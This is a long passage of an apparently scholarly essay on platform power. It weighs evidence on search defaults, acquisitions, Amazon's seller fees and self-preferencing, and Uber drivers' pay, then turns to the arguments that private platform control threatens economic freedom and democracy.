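- **Two days' pay.** Google users could earn $10 by switching for two days, and nobody reminded them to switch back. Of this group, 81 percent accepted. Among those who complied, Bing still had a 46 percent share two months later.

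The first result suggests that the trouble of changing a setting explains very little, because nearly all Google users still chose Google when they were spared that trouble. Many of them thought poorly of Bing until they used it. For some participants, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page. Google users had expected Bing's ordinary results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones.

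The main reasons people gave for keeping Bing after two weeks were that it was better than they expected (66 percent) and that they had got used to it (57 percent). They could give both reasons. The first suggests that they had underestimated Bing, while the second may mean only that they had formed a new habit. In the two-day group, 38 percent of those still using Bing said they preferred it, and 42 percent had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

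Allcott and colleagues then used the results to simulate the American desktop market, with Google and Bing as the only choices. The last column gives the change in users' benefit, in dollars per person per year.

| Simulated change | Google's share | Users' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Everyone makes an active choice | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Everyone knows how good both search engines are | 79.7% | +$0.32 |
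| Everyone chooses actively and knows the quality | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Google shares its click data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |

The researchers estimate that 34 percent of users never pay attention to the default setting. A permanent Bing default does so much harm because some of these users strongly prefer Google but would go on using Bing. Sharing data has a tiny effect because the data improves Bing's results only slightly and people respond weakly to better results. How weakly they respond is uncertain. Reversing Bing's results cut its share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a fall of 9 points.

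The participants were younger and better educated than American adults in general, and none of the results cover phones. Search engines are also unusually easy to leave. The researchers estimated the cost of switching at less than a cent per two-week period, but that estimate doesn't apply to a company moving its records out of Azure.

### Buying possible rivals

A dominant firm can also buy a start-up before the start-up becomes a serious competitor. Suppose the dominant firm earns $100 million a year without a rival, but the two firms would earn $30 million each if the start-up grew to equal it. The start-up's business is then worth $30 million a year to its owners. Preventing that competition is worth $70 million a year to the dominant firm, so it can outbid any buyer who only wants to run the business. The $40 million difference comes from customers and advertisers, who would have got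 better terms from two competing firms.

Facebook, now Meta, agreed to buy the photo-sharing app Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. Makris and Lubinski argue that these purchases changed the structure of public discourse as well as advertising markets. But it is hard to know what would have happened without them. Instagram, which had only about a dozen employees when Facebook bought it, might have become a strong independent rival or struggled without Facebook's servers and advertising business.

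Banning such purchases would also discourage some start-ups, because some founders hope to sell to a large firm and investors back them for the same reason. The evidence on acquisitions is weaker than the evidence on search defaults, because researchers cannot randomly assign start-ups to be bought or left alone.

### What works against concentration

People often use several services at once, which economists call multihoming. In the messaging example, a user who installs the entrant's app and keeps the incumbent's gives up only some time and phone storage. If 50 million of the incumbent's users do this, the entrant has 60 million users and gives 8 + 6 = 14, the same as the incumbent, even though nobody has left the incumbent. Multihoming is easy with free apps. It is harder for a seller who must keep stock and prices correct in five online shops, and harder still for a family that would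 need two sets of phones.

A new kind of product can also make an old network less valuable. On Facebook in the early 2010s, people mostly saw posts from friends and pages they followed, so a new user needed friends there. TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance launched outside China in 2017, showed people videos from strangers and chose each one based on what they had already watched. A new user could enjoy it without knowing anybody. If each million users added only 0.02 to the benefit in the messaging example, the incumbent would give 6.8 and the better entrant 8.2, and people would switch on their own.

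TikTok announced in September 2021 that it had a billion monthly users. Instagram had copied its format the year before, as the theory of cheap imitation would predict, but the copy did not drive TikTok out. However, TikTok was not a typical start-up. Its owner, ByteDance, already ran successful apps in China, spent heavily on advertising, and got many of TikTok's first American users by buying a similar app, Musical.ly. TikTok's success shows that a rich company with a new format can enter social media, but it is weaker evidence that a small company can.

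Search has changed in a similar way. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (September 2025) on Google's search monopoly, the US District Court for the District of Columbia noted that no new search engine had entered the market and no existing rival had taken share from Google. But tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they had once looked up with a search engine. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. Google also benefited from AI, as its American queries rose by 1.5 to 2 percent after it began putting AI-written summaries above its results.

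Chatbot use has grown a great deal since then. OpenAI's Adam Fry said in November 2026 that ChatGPT receives about one search-like query for every five Google receives (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). Its users had increased from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in two months. OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s*, adds that Alphabet's earnings and independent analysts suggest a less clear-cut picture.

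A fifth of the queries may not bring chatbots a fifth of the revenue. At the time of the court's opinion, people seldom used them for shopping queries, which advertisers pay to appear beside, although chatbot companies were adding shopping features. The chatbot market may also be as concentrated as the search market. The US District Court for the District of Columbia cites OpenAI's estimate that it had about 85 percent of the American chatbot market in December 2024.

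Falling costs help entrants most when fixed costs fall. If the service that cost $1 billion a year to run could operate for $100 million, it would break even with about 5 million users instead of 50 million, and a market of 100 million people would have room for many firms. Technical progress can also reduce the need for data. Rizzi gives the example of Google Translate, which needed less data for each language once it adopted neural networks that could apply what they learned from one language to another.

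Entrants can also build on other companies' work. The chatbot company Perplexity, for example, further trains models from firms such as Meta and DeepSeek. Its market value rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2024. But Google estimated that Perplexity received only 30 million queries a day in March 2025, compared with 1.2 billion for ChatGPT. An entrant that builds on a larger firm's technology may also come to depend on that firm, as the boot shop depends on Azure.

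### Better products and protected firms

Low average costs and learning from clicks can give users a cheaper or better service, which rivals have to match, as in any industry. These advantages protect the incumbent when a rival with a better design cannot get enough users to cover its costs, or enough clicks to answer rare queries well.

Network effects are harder to classify. The incumbent messaging service is worth more to each user than the entrant's, 14 points against 9. But 9 of the incumbent's 14 points come from the other users, who would be worth just as much to one another if they all moved to the entrant's better service.

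Switching costs, paid-for defaults and purchases of rivals mostly protect large firms from competition. A default saves people a decision, and the simulated loss from making Bing the default suggests that a well-chosen default is valuable. Its value depends on whether it suits the user, regardless of what the search engine paid for the position. Buying a rival improves a product only if the buyer adds something the smaller company could not have obtained elsewhere.

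In a simulation by Allcott and colleagues, Google would keep about 76 percent of the desktop search market if everyone paid attention and knew how good both search engines were. Most of its share therefore reflects what users prefer, and the remaining share, roughly 13 percentage points, comes from inattention and mistaken beliefs.

This division takes the present quality of both search engines as given. The District Court found that Google's exclusive contracts had kept rivals from gathering the queries they needed to compete and had discouraged investment in search. Some of the quality that users now prefer may therefore result from those contracts. The Bing estimates suggest that missing click data accounts for little of the gap, but Allcott and colleagues did not model what a larger, richer Bing might have spent on improving search.

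## Does platform power limit economic freedom?

A platform can serve its users well and still leave the businesses that sell through it dependent on its decisions. Critics of platform power argue that such businesses are not free, even if shoppers pay low prices. Adam Smith made a similar argument in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He observed that a tradesman with a thousand customers does not depend entirely on any one of them, whereas a feudal lord's tenants depended on the lord for their living. Makris and Lubinski explain in an essay on competition and democracy that Smith valued competitive markets partly because they ended this "servile dependency".

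The boot shop may also have a thousand customers, and it can risk offending any one of them, but not Amazon.

### Competition as a protection of liberty

The ordoliberals were a group of economists and lawyers who gathered at the University of Freiburg in the 1930s. They had watched cartels divide up German industry and concluded that private power, like state power, could threaten freedom. They built a theory of law on this idea. One of them, the lawyer Franz Böhm, called competition the most ingenious device in history for taking away power. If a supplier has ten possible buyers, a buyer who makes unreasonable demands loses the supplier, and no official has to decide what is reasonable. Makris and Lubinski describe competition law, on this view, as a kind of constitution that protects people's autonomy from dominant firms.

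In the United States, Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice from 1916 to 1939, used the phrase "industrial liberty" for a similar ideal. He doubted that people could be really free if they always risked depending on someone else for their living. Khan (2016), in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, finds the same concern behind the Sherman Act of 1890, the first federal law against monopolies. Senator John Sherman said that people who would not submit to an emperor should not submit to "an autocrat of trade". Khan notes that American prices were stable or slowly falling before the Act, and infers that the public resented the industrial trusts' power as well as their prices. This is plausible but not conclusive, because a trust can overcharge while prices in general fall, and senators at the time also complained of "extortion" and "robbery".

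Khan criticizes the consumer welfare standard, the principle that competition law should judge a company's conduct by its effect on consumers. In practice, this usually means its effect on prices and output. American courts adopted the standard in the 1970s and 1980s under the influence of the Chicago School, a group of free-market economists and lawyers. Khan argues that rivals may be gone by the time prices rise, and that competition is easier to preserve than to restore.

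A platform can also have a conflict of interest that doesn't show up in prices. Amazon runs a marketplace, competes with the sellers on it, and offers to deliver their goods. Khan describes how Amazon used its size to get heavy discounts from the delivery companies UPS and FedEx, which then charged other sellers more. This made Amazon's own delivery service more attractive to those sellers, and it could happen without shoppers paying more.

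In *The Age of Extraction* (2025), the law professor Tim Wu argues that Google and Amazon have become essential infrastructure for other businesses and use this position to take a growing share of what those businesses earn, according to Washington Monthly (2025). In Publishers Weekly's summary of *The Age of Extraction*, early platforms brought buyers and sellers together and lowered their costs, but today's dominant firms have turned from enabling trade to extracting wealth from it. Fees that rise once sellers have nowhere else to go would fit this account, but fees could also rise because the service has become better and more expensive to run. The argument therefore needs evidence about what sellers get for their money.

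In Project Syndicate, the Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz disputes that new technology will soon displace today's leading companies. He writes that price competition can leave many firms in business with lower profits, while a race to develop a technology has only one or a few winners. The winners update their products, buy competitors and collect patents, until possible rivals would rather cooperate with them than compete. Kurz estimates that monopoly profits have reached about 25 percent of American corporate income since 1981, compared with 31 percent from 1870 to 1914.

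These estimates depend on what counts as capital. Kurz counts tangible assets such as equipment and buildings, so the return on money spent writing a search engine can show up as monopoly profit. The figures also cover the whole corporate sector and are of little use for predicting how long any one platform will last.

### How a platform can squeeze a seller

Suppose the boot shop sells a pair of boots on Amazon for $100. The shop spends $60 on the boots and its other costs and pays Amazon $30 in charges, so it keeps $10. If Amazon's charges rise by $5, the shop's profit halves to $5, although the shopper still pays $100.

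The shop could sell more through its own website. If advertising and delivery cost $15 a pair there, it could charge $90, keep $15, and save the buyer $10. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition agency, sued Amazon in 2023, when Khan was its chair. The FTC alleges that Amazon pushes sellers far down its search results when they offer lower prices elsewhere. A shop that fears this will charge $100 on its own site too, so Amazon's fees then raise prices even for people who never use Amazon.

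Ranking also helps Amazon sell its other services. Khan reported that sellers who used its warehouses and delivery had a better chance of appearing high in search results. Amazon lets sellers deliver goods themselves and keep the Prime badge, which marks products for fast delivery, but Knox and Milani (2026) argue in *Amazon Is Expanding Its Monopoly* that its delivery targets have made this too risky for most sellers. Both work for the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for independent businesses. They add that Amazon now holds sellers' money for at least seven days after delivery, and that sellers who use its delivery service get paid sooner because it confirms deliveries faster.

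Amazon can also see what every seller sells. Khan retells a press report about a merchant who was selling up to a hundred Pillow Pets (stuffed-animal pillows) a day. Just before the holiday season, Amazon began selling the same product at the same price, with better placement, and the merchant's sales fell to twenty a day. Ordinary shops also study their suppliers' sales before launching their own brands, but Khan argues that Amazon knows much more, including what people search for without finding and what they leave in their baskets. Amazon can let merchants take the risk of trying out a product and wait to see whether it sells. One case does not show how often this happens.

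Suspension is the most drastic measure. If Amazon closed the boot shop's account by mistake in December and took three weeks to answer an appeal, the shop could lose much of its profit for the year. Hiding a seller's products can have the same effect. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), objected to price caps that Amazon sets for independent sellers. Sellers cannot estimate the caps or foresee when Amazon will hide their offers, according to *Platform-to-business Regulation*, a guide for business users from the Bundesnetzagentur, another German regulator. Amazon's German site has more than 200,000 independent sellers and accounts for about 60 percent of the country's online retail sales, PPC Land (2026) reports. Secret caps fail even the less demanding republican test, which requires rules to be publicly known.

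### What sellers pay

Estimates of Amazon's share of a sale range from 15 to 50 percent, largely because they count different charges. Amazon told Modern Retail (2026) that its selling fees are 15 percent or less in most product categories and that its other services are optional. Knox and Milani estimate that sellers pay an average of 23 percent of their revenue to list and advertise their products, up from 20 percent three years earlier. When they include delivery and all other charges, the average is 47 percent, up from 41 percent in 2022.

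The FTC alleges that many sellers pay close to 50 percent. The research firm Marketplace Pulse estimated that the share rose from around 40 percent in 2017 to around 50 percent in 2022, according to Fortune (2024). The 2022 estimate is about nine points higher than Knox and Milani's for the same year, so none of these estimates is very precise.

About half of the 47 percent pays for services other than listing and advertising, mainly storage and delivery, which the boot shop would have to buy anyway. App-store commissions are not directly comparable because an app costs almost nothing to deliver. Apple charged 30 percent on most digital sales when it opened its App Store in 2008, and in 2021 it introduced a 15 percent rate for developers who earned up to $1 million a year.

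Amazon's claim that the other services are optional is only partly convincing. The FTC calls the Prime badge a virtual necessity and alleges that Amazon makes sellers use its delivery service to get the badge. Advertising is optional for each seller, but if every other boot shop pays to appear on the first page, a shop that doesn't pay may end up on the third page. The shops might all be better off if none of them advertised.

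Sellers also have little say over fee increases. When Amazon announced its US fees for 2026, it promised to add no new types of delivery fee and to give at least 90 days' warning of any increase. By July, Knox and Milani listed a 3.5 percent fuel surcharge among Amazon's new fees. They also found that the charge for delivering a small one-pound package worth over $50 had risen from $3.65 to $4.22 in a year.

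### Does Amazon favour its own products?

Self-preferencing is when a platform favours its own products over those of rivals that depend on it. The FTC alleges that Amazon ranks its own products above others that it knows to be better. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, tested part of this claim with a browser extension that recorded participants' search results. Amazon's brands ranked above products that were similar in the ways the researchers could observe. They received 30 to 60 percent of the extra prominence that sponsored products get.

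*Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (Waldfogel, 2024) examined more than 8 million search results from 22 Amazon sites and found that Amazon's own products ranked 24 places higher on average, after adjusting for basic product characteristics. But *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) reports no evidence that Amazon favours its own brands in unpaid search results.

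Shoppers may see differences between products that researchers miss. Amazon's batteries, for example, might rank well because fewer people return them. In Waldfogel's data, however, Amazon's ranking advantage fell from 30 places to 20 shortly after the EU named Amazon a gatekeeper in September 2023, while other major brands kept their positions. Amazon's products are unlikely to have become that much worse so quickly, so about ten places of the advantage probably came from Amazon's own choices. The other twenty could reflect quality, favouritism or both.

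Shoppers may not lose much whether or not a platform shows them its own brands. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) hid Amazon's brands from people shopping on its site in an experiment. The shoppers switched to similar products and didn't search harder or shop more on other sites. A high rank may therefore matter far more to the seller who loses it than to the shopper, and a test that measures only the effect on shoppers could miss most of the harm.

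### Drivers and authors

Workers can depend on a platform as much as shops do. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studies more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain between 2016 and 2024, using data the drivers had a legal right to obtain from the company. Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, first 20 percent and later 25. In 2023 it began setting the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based partly on factors it does not disclose. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid, and Uber barred them from asking.

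After the change, Uber's mean share was still 25 percent, as the company had said. But the median was 29 percent, and Uber took more than half of some fares and lost money on other trips. It also tended to take a larger share of expensive fares, which the mean does not reflect. If Uber takes 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, its mean share is 25 percent, but it gets £17 out of £50, or 34 percent.

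Adjusted for inflation, drivers' average hourly pay fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. These figures include time spent waiting for a job but do not subtract costs such as fuel. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. Experience also became less useful. A statistical model trained on trips from 2022 failed completely to predict pay in 2023. A model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern.

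Binns and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall in pay the new pricing had caused, because passenger demand and the number of drivers may also have changed. The drivers had volunteered through an organisation that represents gig workers, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most drivers. The study is stronger evidence of Uber's control over the terms than of the new pricing's effect on pay. One driver said they had all agreed to the new pricing because they had no other option.

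The evidence is thinner for authors. Stucke and Ezrachi argue in *Looking Up in the Data-Driven Economy* that competition authorities pay too much attention to the prices consumers pay and too little to the people who make the products. One of their examples is Amazon's decision in 2015 to pay some authors by the number of pages people read, which applied only to e-books borrowed through its subscription and lending services. They also cite an Authors Guild survey in which full-time authors' income from writing fell from $25,000 in 2009 to $17,500 in 2015. The survey does not separate Amazon's effect from other changes in publishing.

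### The case for the platforms

Defenders of the consumer welfare standard think competition should serve consumers, even though some sellers will lose. If the law protects the boot shop from a cheaper rival, everyone who buys boots pays higher prices to keep the shop independent. The standard also restrains officials, because an agency loses its case if it can't show higher prices or worse products. If it only had to find "too much power", it could go after almost any successful company, which people who worry about domination have reason to care about. The standard has also had support on the left. Khan notes that the consumer advocate Ralph Nader came to favour a focus on low prices during the inflation of the 1970s.

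The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, replies to the critics in *Monopoly Myths*, arguing that network effects can make concentration good for users. It also defends platforms that compete with their own sellers, comparing them to the pharmacy chain CVS. CVS sells its own aspirin beside Bayer's, usually for less, but still has a reason to stock Bayer's because some customers would otherwise go elsewhere.

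ITIF cites a survey in which people would have wanted an average of $17,530 to give up search engines for a year, and $8,414 to give up email. These are large benefits from free services. But the search figure measures the value of having any search engine, not the value of Google's dominance, because someone who lost Google could use Bing.

ITIF also argues that a platform that exploits its sellers will harm itself, because some sellers will leave, buyers will follow, and the network effect will reverse. That risk protects small sellers only if shoppers notice their absence. In *The Paradoxical Dependence of Amazon & Its Sellers*, Marketplace Pulse counts 500,000 active sellers on Amazon's American site in March 2026, down from 584,000 in January 2025. Fewer than 8,000 of them make half the sales. Amazon's revenue from services to sellers nevertheless rose by 11 percent in 2025, to $172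 billion, according to Modern Retail.

Amazon can apparently lose many small sellers without losing much business, but it does not seem to be driving out independent sellers as a group. Fortune reports that their share of goods sold on Amazon passed 60 percent for the first time in late 2023.

Platforms also give small firms another kind of freedom. Without them, a five-person boot shop would struggle to sell abroad, because it would have to find foreign customers and arrange payment and delivery itself. Amazon says independent sellers have made more than $2.5 trillion in sales through its marketplace since 2000. Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, said in a statement quoted by the NZ Herald that if the FTC won, shoppers would face higher prices and small businesses would have fewer options.

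Critics can accept that sellers gain from platforms and still object to the terms. In the boot example, if the shop could not replace its Amazon sales, it would be better off using Amazon at any charge below $40 a pair, even if a $39 charge left it only $1. A seller's gain from using a marketplace therefore doesn't show that the charges are reasonable.

### Facts and freedom

Part of the dispute is about facts. ITIF says Amazon has only about 4 percent of American retail sales, while Knox and Milani say it has more than 40 percent of online sales. Both figures could be right. Which one matters to the boot shop depends on whether it could replace its online customers with walk-in customers. A study of sellers who leave Amazon would help answer this.

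Whether Amazon's rules raise prices across the internet is also a factual question. If the FTC is right that they do, Amazon's conduct is objectionable even under the consumer welfare standard. The FTC's case was still awaiting trial in July 2026.

The German dispute over price caps would remain even if both sides agreed on the facts. If Amazon published its caps, and they kept prices down without forcing anyone to sell at a loss, a defender of consumer welfare would see nothing to correct. An ordoliberal would still object that Amazon competes with these sellers and should not set their prices, even sensibly. The defender thinks good options are enough to make the boot shop free, while the ordoliberal also wants the shop to be safe from a company that can take those options away.

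This second demand matters most for sellers who cannot easily leave. ITIF points out that many of Amazon's sellers are large businesses with plenty of other ways to reach customers. A famous boot brand sold in hundreds of stores can refuse Amazon's terms, but the five-person shop may have to accept them.

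## Why might private control of platforms endanger democracy?

The boot shop's owner also uses platforms as a citizen. She reads the news through Google, follows her member of parliament on X, and uses Facebook to organise her neighbours against a road closure. Critics say platform owners can silence speakers, skew public debate, and use what they know about people to steer them. They also say that control of essential services, and the wealth it brings, gives the owners power over governments. These claims have different premises, so one could be false even if the others are true.

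### The power to silence

Domination, in Philip Pettit's sense, can affect speech as well as trade. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) describes an employer who could fire a worker for speaking for or against the government, but who lets the worker speak at election time. Pettit says the worker has latitude but not liberty, because speaking still depends on the employer's permission.

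Pettit counts removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these as interference. A platform that deletes a post removes an option. If it secretly hides the post, it arguably misrepresents an option, because the speaker thinks her followers can see what she wrote.

Aytac (2022), in *Digital Domination*, applies Pettit's idea to social media. The argument has four premises:

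1. Citizens of a democracy must be free to take part in public debate and to challenge the government.
2. Much of that debate takes place on a few platforms, whose owners can remove speakers or bury their posts.
3. Citizens do not control how the owners use this power.
4. Leaving is too costly to protect anyone, because the audience stays behind.

Aytac concludes that platform companies dominate citizens, whether or not their decisions are good. Pettit usually treats domination by private parties as a matter of social justice and domination by the state as a threat to democracy. But Aytac calls the platforms' power "quasi-public" because a company that restricts political speech weakens the means by which citizens control the state.

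Aytac accepts that no single platform can keep a speaker out of public debate, and a suspended user can often open another account. Twitter and Facebook suspended Donald Trump in January 2021, and he still won the presidency in 2024, though by then both had let him back. But a local campaigner would not get the television coverage that a former president gets wherever he posts. Aytac also argues that small interferences add up. Facebook's removal of breastfeeding photographs was a minor annoyance to each user, but thousands of removals may have reinforced old norms about women's bodies.

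State regulation places some limits on the companies' power, but Aytac argues that laws use vague terms such as "hate speech", which the companies then interpret. If a law punishes them only for leaving illegal posts up, they have a reason to remove lawful ones too. Facebook has an oversight board that can reverse its decisions, but the board depends on the company's goodwill.

Pettit's "eyeball test" requires only enough protection for people to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He allows that social norms or the prospect of ostracism may sometimes be enough. The objection to platforms is therefore a matter of degree, and is strongest where an owner has little to fear from courts, users or advertisers.

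Platforms gave ordinary people far more ways to speak, but their owners can still hold power over the people who use them. Aytac compares this to a loan, which gives a borrower more options but can leave the lender with power over the borrower. Newspapers have never had to print everyone's letters either, but an editor mainly controls what journalists write, whereas a platform controls what citizens say to one another.

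I find the owners' freedom a harder problem. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated the selection and ordering of posts in feeds such as Facebook's as constitutionally protected speech. A government that took over these decisions would gain power over speech. Pettit's argument shows what is wrong with unchecked power, but not that the state should hold this power instead.

Aytac also objects to platforms' ranking of content, arguing that a feed that rewards outrage makes reasoned discussion harder, but concedes that the evidence on how far algorithms divide people is mixed. On Aytac's account, a feed that made angry confrontation harder would also be a form of domination. Every ranking makes some speech easier to find, so the objection must be to who controls it.

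### Control of public debate

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford University, and his co-authors Barak Richman and Ashish Goel argue that platforms pose a greater danger to politics than to the economy. In the extract published by CIRSD as *How to Save Democracy From Technology*, they find the political case against platforms much more convincing than the economic one, which they call complicated because people value the products and almost every alleged abuse can be defended on grounds of efficiency.

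One concern is that a large platform can amplify or suppress messages on a scale that could sway an election. Fukuyama's working group at Stanford compared the platforms' power to a loaded weapon lying on a table. Fukuyama argues that democracies should not rely on the good intentions of powerful people, since a platform's owner may change. He told ProMarket in 2020 that he wanted institutional safeguards instead.

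In *The Future of Platform Power*, Fukuyama (2021) asked people who wanted platforms to police speech how they would feel if a media tycoon like Rupert Murdoch controlled Twitter. Elon Musk bought Twitter the following year, renamed it X, and spent more than $250 million supporting Trump's 2024 campaign. Fukuyama was right that a platform can pass to an owner with strong political aims. The purchase does not show how many votes such an owner can change, which experiments would have to test.

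The comparison between the economic and political dangers is less convincing. Doubts about the economic harm do not make the political harm larger. The size of the political danger depends on how likely someone is to misuse a platform's power and how much damage that would do, and Fukuyama does not estimate either.

His group's remedy is middleware, software from other companies that sits between a platform and its users. Facebook would still store the shop owner's posts and remove violent or criminal material, but a company of her choice would rank or label the political content she sees, perhaps by favouring local news or marking disputed claims. In the most ambitious version, middleware would replace the platform's whole interface. By 2021 Fukuyama thought only a lighter version, which adds to what the platform shows, was politically feasible.

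He did not expect the market to produce this on its own. Platforms would have to open their systems to middleware companies and probably share advertising revenue with them, and he thought both would require laws. He agreed that splitting Facebook and Google into a dozen companies would solve the problem, but considered that unrealistic.

Critics objected that middleware would not stop hate speech or conspiracy theories, and might give believers their own filter. Fukuyama accepts that it might, but he aims to stop a few companies from amplifying or silencing political speech. He thinks neither governments nor companies may legitimately suppress speech merely because it is false or hateful. Aytac worries that citizens with separate filters may have too little common knowledge to act together. Middleware also raises a privacy problem, because a service that filters posts among friends needs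 data from friends who never chose to use it.

Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, note that middleware, such as feeds built by third parties, can succeed on the big platforms only if those platforms cooperate. Bluesky, a smaller social network, has let anyone build a feed since 2023. It has more than 45 million users and 100,000 such feeds, according to Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*. They interviewed 24 feed builders and two developers of feed-building tools, and analysed 88,302 feeds. Unpaid hobbyists maintain the feeds, and they have less data on user behaviour than Bluesky does. Most also depend on someone else's software, since SkyFeed and similar tools hosted 85 percent of the feeds in 2024.

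Hallinan, Rothenstein and John (2025), in *Stuck in the middleware with you*, found that Bluesky offered many feeds and moderation tools but very few users adopted them. This fits evidence from search engines, where many people never pay attention to the default setting. The owner would keep most of its power over users who never choose a filter. Middleware might still restrain an owner a little, because users who noticed a biased feed could change filters without losing contact with their friends.

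### Surveillance and steering

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff argues that platforms threaten democracy through what they learn about their users. Platforms use some of this data, such as clicks on search results, to improve their services. Zuboff calls the data they collect beyond that need "behavioural surplus". She traces the practice to Google, which began using this surplus in the early 2000s to predict which advertisements people would click.

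Companies sell predictions of people's behaviour to advertisers and compete to make them more accurate. This requires more data, from phones, homes and cars as well as searches. Zuboff's most disputed claim is that the surest way to predict behaviour is to cause it. Her best-known example is Pokémon Go, a game in which players walk around real places to catch imaginary creatures. Businesses paid its maker a fee per visitor to become sites in the game. Zuboff concludes that companies are gaining the power to shape what people do, and that democracy cannot survive if citizens lose the ability to decide for themselves.

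Robertson (2024) points out in *Digital Democracy and Competition Law* that large technology companies hold information on people's political leanings and voting patterns, which they could use to target voters.

Companies almost certainly collect such data and sell advertising based on it, but a company can predict people's behaviour accurately without controlling it. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people buy walking boots in a given month. A platform finds a group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom would buy boots anyway, and shows the whole group an advertisement. If 105 then buy boots, sales are more than ten times the usual rate, but the advertisement caused only five of the 105 purchases.

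The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that when eBay stopped paying for advertisements on searches for its own name, nearly all the visitors came anyway by clicking the free link below. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), the writer Cory Doctorow accuses Shoshana Zuboff of believing the industry's sales talk. He thinks monopoly matters more, because a dominant search engine can mislead people by giving them a bad answer, without any special insight into their minds.

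Zuboff's defenders can reply that five people in a thousand could decide a close election, but votes are harder to influence than boot purchases, and rival campaigns advertise too. Her argument seems stronger in a more modest form, which is that a company that knows what people read, where they go and whom they talk to could embarrass or threaten them, and people who know this may avoid some subjects. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) likewise treats digital advertising as a threat to republican liberty, or freedom from unaccountable power, and this objection does not depend on advertisements working very well.

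### Infrastructure and money

The legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman argues in an essay published on ZNetwork that platforms would threaten democracy even if they spent nothing on lobbying. He defines infrastructure as goods and services that make many other activities possible. The more people need such a service, the more an arbitrary refusal or change of terms can hurt them. Platform owners mostly do not have to answer to voters or courts, as public authorities with comparable power do. Rahman quotes Louis Brandeis's remark that benevolent absolutism is "absolutism all the same" and compares platform owners to nineteenth-century railway companies.

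The strength of the argument depends largely on how easily people can switch services, as it does with sellers on Amazon. It is strong for a company whose records are on Azure and weaker for someone who reads the news on X. One of Rahman's most persuasive examples is Equifax, which isn't a platform. It keeps credit records that affect whether people can borrow, and the people in its files cannot switch to another company because lenders choose the service.

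In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), University of Chicago economist Luigi Zingales describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the banking family that ruled Florence. A firm uses its profits to gain political influence, uses the influence to obtain rules that protect it from competitors, and so earns more profit. Competition normally interrupts the circle, because rivals reduce the firm's profits and lobby for different rules.

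Competition law may be one case of business power bypassing voters. In *The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement*, Lancieri, Posner and Zingales (2022) find no sign that voters wanted the weakening of American antitrust enforcement since the 1960s. Unelected regulators and judges brought it about, and big business appears to have exercised influence behind the scenes. That influence is the hardest part to establish because it leaves few records.

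The International Center for Law and Economics, an American research centre that is sceptical of stronger competition law, disputes the link between a company's size and its political influence. In 2019, Manne and Stapp of the centre compared the retailer Costco, worth $130 billion, with the drug maker Amgen, worth $144 billion. Costco had spent $210,000 on lobbying so far that year, while Amgen had spent $8.54 million, an amount that thousands of smaller firms could afford. They also cite the economist Gordon Tullock's puzzle of why companies spend so little on influencing government decisions worth trillions of dollars. One possible explanation is that the money buys little influence.

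Dispersed groups can also be powerful. Manne and Stapp note that almost every political district in America has a car dealer, and most states prohibit manufacturers from selling cars directly to the public. However, spending would also be low if influence were cheap. Lobbying records also leave out other routes to influence, such as owning a newspaper or a social network.

In *Testing Political Antitrust*, McCarty and Shahshahani (2023) examined nearly a million American lobbying records. They found no strong relationship between an industry's concentration and the concentration of its lobbying, and no evidence that rising concentration had much reduced smaller firms' ability to lobby. Cowgill and colleagues, by contrast, found that firms lobbied more after merging. These results can both be true, because if a merged company and its competitors both spend more, the industry's lobbying can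 grow without becoming more concentrated.

### Are concentrated economies less democratic?

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Antitrust & Democracy* finds little evidence that more concentrated markets lead to less democratic outcomes. Katic and Mizruchi (2025), in *Enemy of the (democratic) state*, wrote that they knew of no earlier study of how concentrated economic power affects a country's level of democracy. Using data on 120 countries from 1988 to 2010, they found that countries with more concentrated economies were less democratic. But they acknowledged that causation may run the other way, because autocrats may prefer a few big companies that are easier to control.

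The economist Seda Basihos uses data on 80 countries from 1990 to 2019 to test whether market power weakens democracy. She measures market power by the markup, the amount by which firms' prices exceed their costs. Because a country's politics can also affect its average markup, she looks at changes caused by chance events at very large firms, such as a supply failure or a successful product. If democracy scores tend to fall after such events raise the average markup, market power is probably part of the cause.

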